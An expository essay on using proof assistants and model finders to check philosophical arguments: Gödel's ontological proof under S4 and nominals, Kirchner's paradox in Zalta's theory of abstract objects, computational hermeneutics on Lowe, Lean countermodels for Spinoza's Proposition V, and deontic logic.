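The proof is valid in K, the weakest of the logics in question, and Isabelle verified it. Nitpick found a model that makes the axioms true and another, with two worlds, in which they hold without modal collapse. However, K allows a world from which no world is accessible. At such a world, a God-like being exists but, oddly, is not *possible*, because nothing is possible there. Requiring every world to be accessible from itself removes the problem.

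Benzmüller leaves it to philosophers and theologians to decide whether the simplification makes the argument more persuasive. There is a strong case that it makes the argument less persuasive. Scott's Implication axiom applies only if one property *necessarily* implies another, whereas the new axiom drops that requirement. Under the new axiom, if wisdom is positive and all wise beings happen to live on one planet, living on that planet is positive too. The change also lets the proof infer directly that something has each positive property, whereas Gödel and Scott could at first conclude only that something *could* have it.

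Benzmüller found the new axiom among the corollaries of Scott's theory. He derives it in two ways, from the theorem that a God-like being exists and from modal collapse. In Scott's theory, then, the reason for believing the axiom is either the argument's conclusion or its worst consequence. The axiom also weakly begs the question by Rushby's tests from the previous section, if Opposites counts as a light addition, because Opposites and the existence of a God-like being at every world together imply the axiom.

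### Three open questions

The *Notes* of 2025 left three questions unanswered. All of them concern S4, in which accessibility is reflexive and transitive but need not be symmetric:

1. In Gödel's argument with the definition of essence repaired, does the possible existence of a God-like being still imply its necessary existence?
2. In the argument with "necessarily implies" repaired, does the same implication hold? And are a thing's essences unique? (The second part was open even in S5.)
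3. In Scott's version, if Gödel's axiom about any number of conjuncts replaces God-likeness, does a God-like being still necessarily exist?

On the third question, Nitpick found S4 countermodels to Scott's original version but none after the replacement, and the provers found no proof.

In July 2026 Benzmüller gave a talk on these questions at a Gödel conference in Berlin and suggested that current AI systems might help settle them. Proofs for the questions about S4 followed within a day, but he did not circulate them because they seemed to rely on terms that the argument's modal logic cannot express.

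The problem comes from the shallow embedding, which treats each proposition as a function from worlds to truth values. One such function is true only at a particular world w, so it amounts to the sentence "this is world w". Ordinary modal logic can't express this sentence because it has no names for worlds. Hybrid logic extends modal logic with such names, called nominals, and so can express it.

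Nominals make the axioms stronger. For any world w, take the collapse principle p → □p and let p be the nominal "this is world w". Since p is true at w, it is true at every world accessible from w, so no world other than w is accessible from w. This is a correct theorem about the embedding, but someone who accepts Gödel's axioms for properties expressible in Gödel's logic has not agreed to apply them to "being at world w".

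The two do differ. Benzmüller gives a sentence that uses only the modal language, roughly that at every world some true proposition is as specific as a proposition can be. Isabelle can prove it by taking "this is world w" as the proposition. He also describes a model in which worlds are infinite sequences of zeros and ones, and each proposition depends on only finitely many places in the sequence. Looking at one more place always splits such a proposition into two narrower ones, so none is as specific as possible and the sentence is false in this model.

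### The empty conjunction

Benzmüller therefore looked for proofs without nominals, and found that the answer to all three questions is yes. The proofs depend on what Gödel meant by "any number of summands". If the number can be zero, the axiom covers the empty conjunction, which is a conjunction of no properties. Everything has the empty conjunction, since it contains no property that a thing could lack.

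Suppose that there is no God-like being at world w. Let N be the property of being such that no God-like being exists, and choose a collection of properties that varies from world to world. Where there is no God-like being, the collection is empty. Where there is one, it contains both being God-like and not being God-like, among other properties. The proof then runs as follows:

1. N is necessarily equivalent to the conjunction of the collection. At worlds without a God-like being, everything has N, and everything has the empty conjunction. At worlds with one, nothing has N, and nothing can be both God-like and not.
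2. At w the collection is empty, so it contains no property that fails to be positive. By the conjunction axiom, N is positive at w.
3. N necessarily implies not being God-like, so by Implication, not being God-like is positive at w.
4. Being God-like is also positive, as the conjunction of all positive properties. This contradicts Opposites, so there is a God-like being at w.

Since w could be any world, a God-like being exists at every world. The proof works in K, without assuming symmetry, reflexivity or transitivity. Nitpick could not find a countermodel in S4 because none exists. Modal collapse also follows in K.

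Benzmüller considers this answer too easy to be convincing, because step 2 relies on an empty conjunction to make the absence of God a positive property. He therefore restricted the axiom to collections of at least two different properties and proved the results again, still without nominals. In the new proof, the collection at w contains two positive properties, one of which is the trivial property that everything has.

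The restriction created a difficulty for the second question, because the possibility of a God-like being can no longer be proved in the version with "necessarily implies" repaired. In a countermodel with one world and one individual, the individual does not exist in that world and the only positive property is the empty one. Benzmüller solves this by using the repaired notion in the definition of essence and the ordinary one in Implication. In this amended theory, a God-like being necessarily exists and a thing's essences are unique. But the question in the *Notes* was about a different version, for which his answer under the restricted axiom still requires an extra assumption.

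The answer to the first question reverses under a different restriction, which requires each property in the collection to be positive at every accessible world as well as at w, but sets no minimum number of properties. This blocks the proof above, because not being God-like is never positive at a world where being God-like is positive.

| Reading of the conjunction axiom | Gödel's argument with essence repaired, in S4 |
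|---|---|
| Any number of properties, including none | Valid |
| At least two different properties | Valid |
| Any number, all positive at every accessible world too | Countermodel |
| At least two, all positive at every accessible world too | Countermodel |

Benzmüller prefers the second reading because a conjunction with "summands" should have something to conjoin, and because Gödel's footnote doesn't mention accessible worlds. He acknowledges that this choice is based on wording. He also found that in two of the theories, including the amended one, the restricted axiom and the others together imply the unrestricted axiom, so readers who accept those theories must accept the empty conjunction too.

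### The audit

The worry about nominals also applied to earlier results. Automated provers had found many of the proofs in the *Notes*, and a theorem's statement does not show which terms its proof used. Benzmüller therefore developed a program, the detector, that checks whether each property or proposition substituted in the recorded proofs belongs to the modal language.

The *Notes* contain 427 facts, counting axioms and definitions. The detector certified 313 of them. It found no nominals in the other 114, but their proofs contained terms it could not certify, nearly all of them placeholders that a prover had introduced for objects it needed to refer to. Benzmüller supplied a proof with the steps written out for each of the 114, and the detector certified those proofs. One of his own new proofs did contain a term outside the modal language. It was meant to show that symmetry, which the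 *Notes* had assumed for one result, is not needed there. After the detector flagged this proof, Benzmüller found a simpler one that stays within the modal language and needs no condition on accessibility.

These figures depend on the detector, which Benzmüller corrected several times. An earlier version of the paper reported 403 certified facts and 24 uncertified ones because the detector had overlooked lemmas that the provers leave behind. The detector also missed a nominal in a proof by Björn Lindheim, who was working with a team of Claude agents. Benzmüller fixed that gap, but a nominal can still be hidden in a part of the proof that the basic check skips. He added a stricter check that examines every relevant term, and his own results pass it.

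Isabelle and Lean have both verified the paper's theorems, so a mistake in one system's kernel or embedding would go unnoticed only if it also occurred in the other. Most of the countermodels depend on Isabelle alone, because Lean has no counterpart to Nitpick. Agreement between the systems is also not evidence of what Gödel meant, because both start from the same reading of his manuscript.

Claude's part in the original answers is hard to determine. Benzmüller writes that he worked continuously with Claude to develop the Lean formalization, the detector and parts of the Isabelle formalization, and that Claude helped him draft the paper. He checked and revised every claim himself. He does not credit Claude with the proofs that appeared within a day of his talk. The key idea of the later proof was the varying collection of properties, which he describes as "found by hand" after the automated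 provers had stopped. This rules out the provers as the source of the idea but leaves open whether Claude suggested it.

The agents' contribution is clearer in the follow-up. Within days, Lindheim's system settled several questions that Benzmüller had left open. He had needed nominals to show that the restricted conjunction axiom leads back to the unrestricted one, and the agents proved it without them. They also found a model in which Gödel's repaired axioms are true but the sentence about maximally specific propositions is false, so the gap between the embedding and the modal logic exists for Gödel's own theory too. Lean checked the agents' proofs.

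## A paradox found in Zalta's theory of abstract objects

In 2017 Daniel Kirchner, then a master's student in Berlin, found a contradiction in Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects, which covers fictional characters, Platonic Forms, possible worlds and numbers. The theory is much larger than the handful of axioms and definitions that produced the contradiction in Gödel's manuscript. Zalta published it as a book in 1983 and still revises it in an online monograph, *Principia Logico-Metaphysica*.

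### Encoding and exemplifying

Sherlock Holmes is a detective, but no client could have hired him. Zalta explains this with the philosopher Ernst Mally's idea that there are two ways of having a property. *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2017) compares Holmes with Pinkerton, a real American detective. Pinkerton *exemplifies* being a detective, which is how ordinary things have their properties. Holmes is an abstract object that *encodes* being a detective and everything else the stories attribute to him. He doesn't exemplify being a detective, but he does exemplify being a fictional character and having no mass. Zalta writes Fx for "x exemplifies F" and xF for "x encodes F".

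Every object exemplifies either a given property or its negation, but an abstract object may encode neither. If the stories don't settle whether Holmes has a mole on his left foot, he encodes neither having one nor lacking one. An abstract object can also encode both being round and being square without contradiction, because nothing exemplifies both.

The comprehension principle specifies which abstract objects there are:

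∃x(A!x ∧ ∀F(xF ↔ φ))

Here A!x means that x is abstract, and φ is any condition on properties that doesn't contain x. Zalta defines an abstract object as one that could not be concrete. For every such condition φ, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet it. For Holmes, the condition is roughly that he has the property F in the stories. Abstract objects are identical if they necessarily encode the same properties, so there is only one such object for each condition.

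### The original paradox

The theory also uses expressions of the form [λx φ] to name the property of being an x such that φ. For example, [λx (Dx ∧ Vx)] could name the property of being a detective and a violinist. Under a law called β-conversion, a thing exemplifies [λx φ] if and only if φ is true of it.

Now let K be [λx ∃F(xF ∧ ¬Fx)], the property of encoding some property that one doesn't exemplify. Holmes seems to have it, since he encodes being a detective. But K leads to a contradiction:

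1. By the comprehension principle, there is an abstract object a that encodes K and nothing else.
2. Suppose that a exemplifies K. Then a encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify. The only property it encodes is K, so it doesn't exemplify K.
3. Suppose instead that a doesn't exemplify K. Then a encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify, namely K. So it exemplifies K.

Romane Clark described this paradox in 1978, and George Boolos reconstructed it independently. It resembles Russell's paradox about sets. Zalta blocked it with a grammatical rule that barred claims about encoding from the condition in a λ-expression. Under this rule K was not well-formed, so the argument could not begin.

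### Fitting the theory into HOL

This rule makes the theory hard to embed in HOL, where "every x is such that φ" is a statement about the function that takes each x to the truth value of φ. Any condition used in a generalization must therefore define a function. Zalta's theory allows generalizations that use the condition "x encodes a property that x doesn't exemplify" (it is a theorem that not everything meets it), but must not turn this condition into a property. Oppenheimer and Zalta argued in 2011 that logics built on functions, like HOL, cannot properly represent the theory. Early attempts to embed it supported their argument. Kirchner (2017), in *Representation and Partial Automation of the Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Isabelle/HOL*, reports that the contradiction could still be rebuilt in the background logic despite considerable efforts to exclude the expressions that produce it.

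HOL also treats two functions as identical if they always have the same values. Zalta wants finer distinctions between properties. Nothing could be a barber who shaves all and only those who don't shave themselves, and nothing could be a set of all sets that aren't members of themselves, but these can still be different properties. In his theory, properties are identical only if the same objects necessarily encode them.

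Kirchner solved these problems by adapting a model proposed by Peter Aczel. The model starts with simple items called urelements and treats a property as a set of them. An abstract object is a set of properties, and it encodes the properties in that set. The model also assigns each abstract object one urelement as a proxy, and the object exemplifies the properties its proxy belongs to. There are more sets of properties than urelements, so some abstract objects have to share a proxy and therefore exemplify exactly the same properties. This fits Zalta's theory, in which the same result is a theorem. Kirchner added possible worlds, and also a set of "states" at which properties can differ even if they necessarily belong to the same things.

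He then defined a new kind of λ-expression instead of using the one built into HOL. It obeys β-conversion only if the condition φ has the same truth value for any two objects that share a proxy. The embedding permits the expression K, but β-conversion isn't provable for it, so steps 2 and 3 of the paradox fail.

As with the nominals in Gödel's argument, an embedding like this can make it possible to prove sentences that don't follow from the theory itself. Kirchner therefore derived Zalta's axioms and rules from the model and used only these in later proofs. Kirchner and colleagues found that the resulting computer proofs were about as long as the ones on paper and matched them almost step for step.

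The embedding weakens the claim that HOL can't represent the theory, but not necessarily the claim that relations are more fundamental than functions. Kirchner had to add separate types for relations, and he considers the second claim still open.

### How the contradiction returned

Kirchner wanted to confirm that every λ-expression allowed by Zalta's grammar obeyed β-conversion in the embedding. He could not prove this for some expressions containing definite descriptions, and with Isabelle's help he showed that β-conversion doesn't hold for them in general in Aczel's model. The model might have been at fault, so he assumed β-conversion for these expressions to find out how he would have to change the model, and derived a contradiction. Because the proof used only Zalta's axioms and rules, he could translate it back into the language of the monograph, and Zalta confirmed it.

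The source of the trouble was a gap in the grammatical rule. Encoding claims inside a description did not count as parts of the surrounding sentence, so the rule did not exclude them. Write ιy φ for "the y such that φ", and let U be a property that everything has, such as being such that every proposition implies itself. The grammar then allowed this expression:

K* = [λx U ιy(y = x ∧ ∃F(xF ∧ ¬Fx))]

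It looks like a roundabout way of attributing a trivial property to x, but it has the same effect as K:

1. Suppose that x encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify. Then exactly one thing fits the description, namely x. Since everything has U, the sentence after λx is true.
2. Suppose that x encodes no such property. Then nothing fits the description, so the sentence after λx is false.
3. By β-conversion, the things that exemplify K* are therefore exactly those that encode a property they don't exemplify.
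4. By the comprehension principle, there is an abstract object that encodes K* and nothing else. It exemplifies K* if and only if it doesn't.

Step 2 uses the rule that a simple sentence with an empty description is false, which also made the one-premise version of Anselm's argument work. Descriptions in Zalta's theory pick out whatever fits them at the actual world, so the argument establishes step 3 only for the actual world. That is enough for a contradiction, and Kirchner notes that similar constructions work without this restriction.

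Readers had missed the problem partly because the exception for descriptions had harmless uses. The monograph contained expressions like [λy F ιx(xG)], where the description doesn't mention y and so picks out the same thing whatever y is. Nobody had considered that y could also occur inside the description, in a claim about what y encodes. None of the monograph's theorems depended on such an expression, so no strange result made readers suspicious. The gap was also easy to miss because it was in the definition of "subformula", which few people would read as carefully as an axiom.

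In Gödel's case, LEO-II derived the contradiction by itself, but here the clue was a proof that Kirchner could not complete. An inconsistent theory has no model, so anyone who tries to derive all its laws from a model must get stuck somewhere. The place where Kirchner got stuck led him to the faulty rule. Getting stuck is a good reason to check for an inconsistency, but it doesn't prove there is one, since the model may be the wrong one.

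### The repair

Kirchner could immediately offer several repairs that would preserve every theorem in the monograph. The obvious one was to extend the ban on encoding claims to descriptions. Zalta instead dropped the ban. As Kirchner and colleagues explained in 2019, λ-expressions may now contain any encoding claims, but some of these expressions don't name a property. Zalta's free logic already allowed for descriptions that pick out nothing, and it now covers λ-expressions too.

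The old paradox now becomes a proof that the property K does not exist, since its existence would imply a contradiction. The object in step 1 of the original argument no longer leads to one. No property is identical to K, so the condition "F is identical to K" yields an object that encodes no properties.

More generally, an expression [λx φ] names no property if two things necessarily exemplify the same properties but φ is true of only one of them. If the expression did name a property, that property would distinguish the two.

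The drawback is that a grammatical λ-expression may no longer name anything, so a user may have to prove that a property exists before applying a general law about properties to a complex expression for it. In 2017 Kirchner warned that the philosophical implications of such a radical change still needed study.

In return, every sentence, including those about encoding, now expresses a proposition. Zalta's theorem that a proposition is necessarily true if and only if it is true at every possible world therefore covers sentences about encoding too. The revised theory can also define existence in terms of the two ways of having a property. An individual exists if it exemplifies some property, and a property exists if something encodes it. Existence here means only that there is such a thing, so Holmes exists in this sense too.

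The model also led to new theorems. One of Zalta's axioms implies that something could have been concrete although it actually isn't, which requires at least two possible worlds. The theory also requires at least one ordinary and one abstract object, and these must have different urelements. Two urelements and two worlds make four pairs, and a property can be true or false at each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible properties. The monograph had claimed only that there are at least six. Kirchner and colleagues used the count as a lead, since a count in a model doesn't establish what follows from the axioms, and then proved within the theory that there are at least 16.

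### The natural numbers

Kirchner continued the project in his doctoral dissertation, which he summarizes in *Computer-Verified Foundations of Metaphysics* (2024). Its main result concerns Uri Nodelman and Zalta's construction of the natural numbers, which follows a method developed by the logician Gottlob Frege. Frege had tried to derive arithmetic from logic, but Russell showed that his system was inconsistent.

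Zalta's theory treats numbers, like Sherlock Holmes, as abstract objects. The number of Gs is, roughly, the abstract object that encodes every property whose ordinary instances can be paired one-to-one with the ordinary things that are G. For example, Mars has two moons, so the number two encodes the property of being a moon of Mars but doesn't exemplify it.

Kirchner used Isabelle to verify that the Dedekind-Peano postulates follow. According to these postulates, zero is a number, every number has exactly one successor, zero is not a successor, and different numbers have different successors. The last postulate, the principle of induction, is that a property belongs to every number if it belongs to zero and to the successor of every number that has it.

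The derivation needs a relation that holds between each number and the next. Numbers are defined by what they encode, so the definition of this relation involves encoding, and after the repair its existence is no longer automatic. Kirchner's formalization includes a broader principle about which relations exist, and the existence of this relation follows from it. He says that understanding this issue better led to new results about the numbers. A sceptic can still object that the broader principle is a further assumption, so Isabelle has verified that arithmetic follows from Zalta's axioms, not from logic alone.

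The embedding also guarantees that the theory is consistent if HOL is. This guarantee covers only the part of the theory in which individuals can be abstract but relations can't. A more general version includes abstract relations, which Zalta uses to treat whole mathematical theories as abstract objects. That version may be stronger than standard set theory, which is stronger than HOL, so embedding it would probably require a stronger base logic. In 2024 Kirchner described this as an unsolved problem.

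### What kind of error this was

The mistake Kirchner discovered was in the theory's rules for forming expressions. It did not refute any claim about fictional characters or numbers, and Zalta could correct it without giving up the distinction between encoding and exemplifying or the comprehension principle for abstract objects. It was still serious, because the inconsistent version of the theory could be used to prove the negation of any of its theorems.

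A philosophical lesson of Clark's original paradox is that a meaningful condition need not correspond to a property. Zalta had accepted this decades earlier, but Kirchner found that the rule meant to enforce it failed to do so.

Zalta's theory was unusually well suited to computer checking. It was long, and the contradiction arose from the interaction of rules that each looked harmless, a kind of fault that human readers easily overlook. Zalta had also already written the theory as a formal system, so he could check the contradiction against his own rules, whereas with Anselm people could disagree about whether a fault was in the argument or in the translation. Few philosophical theories are stated as precisely as Zalta's, and anyone who wants to check a less precise one has to do much of the philosophical work before the tools are useful.

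The consistency result answers the suspicion that it is incoherent to speak of an object that encodes being both round and square, but it doesn't answer the objection that Arthur Conan Doyle created Holmes in the 1880s. The comprehension principle implies that there is an object encoding all of Holmes's properties whether or not anyone ever writes about him. A philosopher who thinks that authors create their characters will deny that this object is Holmes, even though the theory is consistent.

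## Testing rival readings of Lowe and Spinoza

When a philosopher leaves assumptions unstated, readers may disagree about what they are. Provers and model finders can show which assumptions would make the argument valid. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used them this way in *A Case Study on Computational Hermeneutics*, which examines an argument for God's existence that the philosopher E. J. Lowe published in 2013.

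### Lowe's premises

Lowe's argument starts from abstract things, such as numbers, and ends with a God on whom they depend. A necessary being, in his terms, exists at every possible world, and a contingent being exists at some worlds but not all. Concrete beings exist in time, and abstract beings exist in neither space nor time. He has eight premises:

1. God is by definition both necessary and concrete.
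2. There are necessary abstract beings.
3. Every abstract being is dependent.
4. Every dependent being depends for its existence on some independent being.
5. A contingent being can't explain why a necessary being exists.
6. The existence of a dependent being needs an explanation.
7. No dependent being explains its own existence.
8. Only the things on which a dependent being depends can explain its existence.

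Lowe concludes that there is a necessary concrete being. He leaves open what "depends" and "explains" mean, and how the two are related.

### Seven rounds

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call their method computational hermeneutics, after the traditional name for the theory of interpretation. They translate the argument into a chosen logic, test it with provers and a model finder, revise the premises, definitions or logic, and test again. They always test the whole argument, because how well one sentence is translated depends on how the others are. Even a simple argument can need several hundred tests, which would take weeks or months by hand.

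The method relies on the principle of charity, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller take from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Under this principle, roughly, we should interpret other people so that we agree with them as far as possible. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller therefore assume that Lowe's conclusion follows from his premises, and they reject any translation on which it doesn't. This makes the method good at finding missing premises, but it also means the method can't show that Lowe reasoned badly.

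| Round | Main change | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close translation of Lowe's premises | No proof, even in S5 |
| 2 | Abstract things are necessarily abstract, and concrete things exist | Symmetric |
| 3 | "Explains" is the reverse of "depends on" | Every world accessible from itself |
| 4 | Whatever depends on a thing can't exist without it | None |
| 5 | "Necessary" is a label, with no possible worlds | None |
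| 6 | "Necessary concrete" means "necessarily concrete" | Every world accessible from itself |
| 7 | As in 6, with a new account of "necessary" | Symmetric |

In the first round, Isabelle proved some of Lowe's intermediate steps, including that concrete beings exist at every world. But Nitpick found a countermodel to the main conclusion. A model with two worlds, each accessible from both, shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. The numbers seven and eight exist at both worlds, a chair exists only at the first and a stone only at the second. Both numbers depend on the chair at the first world and on the stone at the second. The numbers also depend on each other, and each explains the other's existence. All the premises are true, since no contingent being explains a number and no number explains itself, but the conclusion is false because the only necessary beings are abstract.

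The second round closed the gap by adding two premises and a condition on accessibility. The resulting proof doesn't use premises 5 to 8, so it doesn't depend on anything Lowe wrote about explanation. The additions also prove too much. Suppose that a chair is concrete at our world but doesn't exist at some accessible world. A thing must exist at a world to be concrete there, so the chair is not concrete at that other world. In this version "abstract" means "not concrete", so the chair is abstract there, and necessarily so. Because accessibility is symmetric, the chair is abstract at our world too, which is a contradiction. The chair therefore exists at every accessible world, which makes it a necessary concrete being, and that is Lowe's definition of God. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did confirm that the premises don't make *everything* exist necessarily, but only because abstract things can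 still be contingent, so their check didn't reveal the problem with concrete things such as chairs.

The third round dropped these additions along with premises 6 to 8, and assumed that y explains x if and only if x depends on y. This makes the proof short. The number seven is a necessary abstract being, so it depends on some independent being g. Since g is independent, it isn't abstract, so it is concrete. By the new assumption, g explains seven, and no contingent being can do that, so g is necessary.

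Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think that this version may be the closest to Lowe's own, but that is doubtful because Lowe explicitly denied that explanation is just dependence in reverse. Seven can't exist without eight, for instance, but it doesn't exist *because* eight does. For the proof, it would be enough to add the weaker premise that some independent being explains the existence of each dependent one. Lowe could accept this and still distinguish explanation from dependence.

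The next two rounds challenged Lowe's description of his argument. He had mentioned a definition of dependence on which a thing can't exist without what it depends on, but he said his argument didn't use it. The fourth round showed that with half of this definition, the argument doesn't need the concept of explanation. If seven exists at every accessible world and can't exist without g, then g exists at all of them too. In the fifth round, "necessary" and "contingent" were just labels for two kinds of thing, and the argument was still valid in ordinary first-order logic. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller conclude that this variant is not really modal, although Lowe had claimed that his argument was. But the proof would work just as well if "necessary" meant "blue", so it may show only that the fifth version leaves out what Lowe was talking about.

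The last two rounds brought necessity back by changing the premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller redefined God as a being that is *necessarily concrete*, which they concede is arguably no longer an interpretation of Lowe's text. The sixth round counts a being as necessary if it is necessarily abstract or necessarily concrete, and the seventh if it is abstract or concrete at every accessible world. They prefer the seventh account because it better fits their intuitive idea of a necessary being, although the proof then requires that abstract things be necessarily abstract. Chairs no longer count as gods in this version, because "abstract" and "concrete" are now separate terms and a chair can be neither at a world where it doesn't exist.

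### Choosing a version

In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) set out criteria for choosing between translations. The translated argument should be valid, and its premises should be consistent, needed for the conclusion, and not question-begging. They add two criteria from the philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. A translation of a sentence is reliable if no intuitively bad argument containing that sentence comes out valid, and it is more ambitious the more intuitively good arguments come out valid. Simplicity and closeness to the original grammar can also count.

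The 2019 paper calls the seventh version the "most" adequate, with "most" in quotation marks. The earlier case study explicitly does not call it the best, and claims only that it strikes the best balance between interpreting Lowe and criticising him. Neither paper compares the seven versions criterion by criterion. Such a comparison would have been useful, since the second version fails the test of reliability by making it valid to infer that a chair exists necessarily from the fact that it is concrete.

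Fuenmayor and Benzmüller invite readers to continue the process until they reach their own reflective equilibrium, a state in which principles and particular judgements fit together. The rounds are most useful as a list of options for a defender of Lowe, who has to add something and can now see the drawbacks of each addition.

### Spinoza's fifth proposition

Lowe's argument was assumed to be valid out of charity, but interpreters disagree about whether Baruch Spinoza's is. Spinoza wrote his *Ethics* (1677) in the style of Euclid, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions. Part I argues that there is only one substance, which he calls God or Nature. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict de Spinoza* explains, a substance needs nothing else to exist or to be conceived. An attribute is what the intellect perceives as a substance's essence, such as thought or extension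 (being spread out in space). Everything else, including cats and people, is a mode, a way that the substance is.

Proposition V is that no two substances have the same nature or attribute. The case for a single substance depends on it. God exists and has every attribute, and every substance has at least one, so a second substance would have to share an attribute with God.

In his proof, Spinoza considers two ways substances could differ. If they differ in their attributes, he writes, the reader will concede that there is only one substance with a given attribute. If they differ in their modes, we can set the modes aside, because a substance is prior to its modes, and then nothing distinguishes the substances.

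In *A Study of Spinoza's Ethics* (1984), Jonathan Bennett objected to both halves. He argued that the priority of substances over their modes doesn't justify ignoring the modes. Even if it did, the proof would show only that two substances can't have *all* their attributes in common. Leibniz had already raised the second objection against Spinoza, arguing that one substance could have attributes A and B, and another A and C.

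Michael Della Rocca defends Spinoza with the Principle of Sufficient Reason, according to which every fact has an explanation. If two substances are distinct, something must explain why they are two and not one, and only a difference in attributes could do so. Nakamura (2026), in *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4*, tested whether this principle yields Proposition V. Let A(a,s) mean that a is an attribute of the substance s. Nakamura's formulas amount to these:

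- **Proposition V:** ∀s∀t∀a ((A(a,s) ∧ A(a,t)) → s = t). Substances that share any attribute are identical.
- **Distinguishability:** if s and t are different substances, there is an attribute that one has and the other lacks.

Nakamura uses distinguishability to represent Della Rocca's principle and proves in six lines of Lean that substances sharing *every* attribute are identical. If they were distinct, one would have an attribute that the other lacked.

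Proposition V doesn't follow from distinguishability. Suppose substance c has extension and thought, while substance d has only extension. Distinguishability is true because only c has thought, but Proposition V is false because two substances share extension. Nakamura's countermodel has the same basic structure, with four objects: two substances, an attribute they share and an attribute that only one has. Nakamura built it by hand, and Lean checked that it satisfies distinguishability and violates Proposition V.

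An earlier draft contained a Lean theorem whose name implied that Proposition V was not derivable, but the theorem stated only the trivial proposition "True", so Lean accepted it. Nakamura removed it and recommends that formal projects support claims of non-derivability with countermodels or leave them in prose.

### Does the countermodel settle the dispute?

Nakamura writes that neither side can dismiss this new kind of evidence without engaging Lean's kernel. But a defender of Spinoza can accept everything the kernel checked and deny that distinguishability captures Della Rocca's argument. There are good grounds for doing so. Edamura, in *Discussions of 1P5 in Spinoza's Ethics and the Guéroult-Loeb Interpretation*, reconstructs a fuller argument that Della Rocca gave in 2002, which comes to this:

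1. Suppose that two substances, c and d, share extension.
2. Extension can't account for the difference between them, because both have it.
3. To conceive of c, one has to conceive of how it differs from d.
4. So one can't conceive of c through extension alone.
5. But each attribute of a substance is sufficient, without the others, for conceiving of that substance.
6. This contradicts step 4, so c and d can't share extension.

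This argument addresses the case that Leibniz and Bennett raised, but distinguishability leaves out step 5, so the countermodel refutes a weaker defence than the one Della Rocca offered. The fuller argument is valid, and a prover could do little more than confirm that. The dispute would then move to the premises, especially step 3. Edamura doubts that step because one could perhaps conceive of c through its intrinsic properties alone, without comparing it to anything. Compressing steps 3 and 5 into a single axiom that each attribute of a substance distinguishes it from every other substance would not help, because that axiom restates Proposition V and Rushby's test for begged questions would flag it.

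Nakamura acknowledges that the result doesn't address what Della Rocca calls Spinoza's "thoroughgoing" commitment to the principle. The obvious formalization of the principle is that any two distinct things differ in some property. Lean can prove this without any premises, because if c and d are distinct, c has the property of being identical to c and d lacks it. A useful version would have to restrict which properties count, and each restriction would be a further claim about what Spinoza meant.

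Don Garrett's 1990 defence of Proposition V is also untested. It relies on modes, as Edamura explains. Suppose two substances share extension and don't differ in their modes of extension. If the modes are literally the same, each mode is in two substances, which Garrett takes Spinoza's definitions and axioms to exclude. If there are two exactly similar sets of modes, we have no way to conceive of one set as different from the other, since each mode has a counterpart with matching relations. Nakamura's countermodel can't represent this reasoning because its only modes are the attributes themselves, which are classed as modes for convenience.

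That convenience also limits the result, as Nakamura acknowledges. The countermodel shows only that Proposition V doesn't follow from the encoded definitions plus distinguishability, because it doesn't satisfy all the encoded axioms. Two of those axioms are that every attribute is conceived through itself and that whatever is conceived through itself is also "in itself", meaning that it exists independently. The encoding defines a substance as something that is both in itself and conceived through itself, so these axioms make every attribute a substance, but the countermodel treats attributes as non-substances.

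Nakamura expects a richer model to remove this limit but did not build one. The two axioms, at least, are easy to satisfy. In one model, c has extension and thought, d has extension and a third attribute, and each of the three attributes is a substance whose only attribute is itself. No two of these five substances have exactly the same attributes, so distinguishability holds, and c and d still share extension. Someone would have to check this model against the remaining axioms.

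The encoding treats attributes as substances, and Martial Guéroult and Louis Loeb attributed a similar view to Spinoza. On their reading, God is composed of infinitely many simple substances, each with a single attribute. Proposition V then excludes only substances that differ in number and in nothing else. If they are right, Nakamura's six-line theorem is roughly the whole of Proposition V, not a fragment of it. John Carriero has objected that Spinoza also argues that God is indivisible, which is hard to reconcile with God's having substances as parts.

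### God's attributes

Nakamura found a similar gap in the argument for Proposition XIV, that there is no substance except God. That argument requires every attribute of any substance to belong to God. Nakamura tried to derive this from a principle of plenitude, that every attribute of a substance belongs to *some* god. The derivation fails because there is a countermodel with two gods, one of which has an attribute that the other lacks. Adding the premise that there is at most one god makes the derivation work. But Nakamura regards this as moving the assumption elsewhere, since the new premise is a substantial claim, though weaker than Proposition XIV.

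This gap, too, depends on the encoding. Nakamura's definition requires a god to have at least one attribute and to be absolutely infinite, a term it leaves undefined. It doesn't require a god to have every attribute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats having all possible attributes as part of Spinoza's definition of God. On that reading, the disputed step is true by definition, and the countermodel doesn't count against Spinoza, because one of its two gods lacks an attribute and so isn't a god.

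Pommeret's *Preuves en déduction naturelle du livre I de l'Ethique de Spinoza* (2025) presents proofs of all 36 propositions of Part I, using a different encoding that builds on Charles Jarrett's 1978 formalization. This is compatible with Nakamura's countermodel, because any valid proof of Proposition V must either use a premise that is false in the countermodel or give the proposition a weaker meaning. A reader can compare the two encodings to look for such a premise and then ask whether Spinoza accepted it.

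## Gewirth's and Kant's moral theories in a proof assistant

Alan Gewirth and Immanuel Kant tried to prove claims about what people ought to do. Formalizing such claims requires deontic logic, which adds a symbol O, where Op means "it ought to be the case that p". In the simplest version, standard deontic logic, the accessible worlds are the ideal ones, and Op is true if p is true at all of them. The logic assumes there is always at least one ideal world, so p and ¬p can't both be obligatory.

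### Duties after wrongdoing

This works well until somebody does something wrong. A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies to people who have broken another duty. Let h stand for "you harm your neighbour" and a for "you make amends":

1. You ought not to harm your neighbour: O¬h.
2. It ought to be that if you do no harm, you don't make amends: O(¬h → ¬a).
3. If you do harm your neighbour, you ought to make amends: h → Oa.
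4. You harm your neighbour: h.

These sentences could easily all be true, but standard deontic logic makes them contradictory. Sentences 1 and 2 imply that there is no harm in any ideal world, and therefore no amends, so O¬a holds. Sentences 3 and 4 imply Oa.

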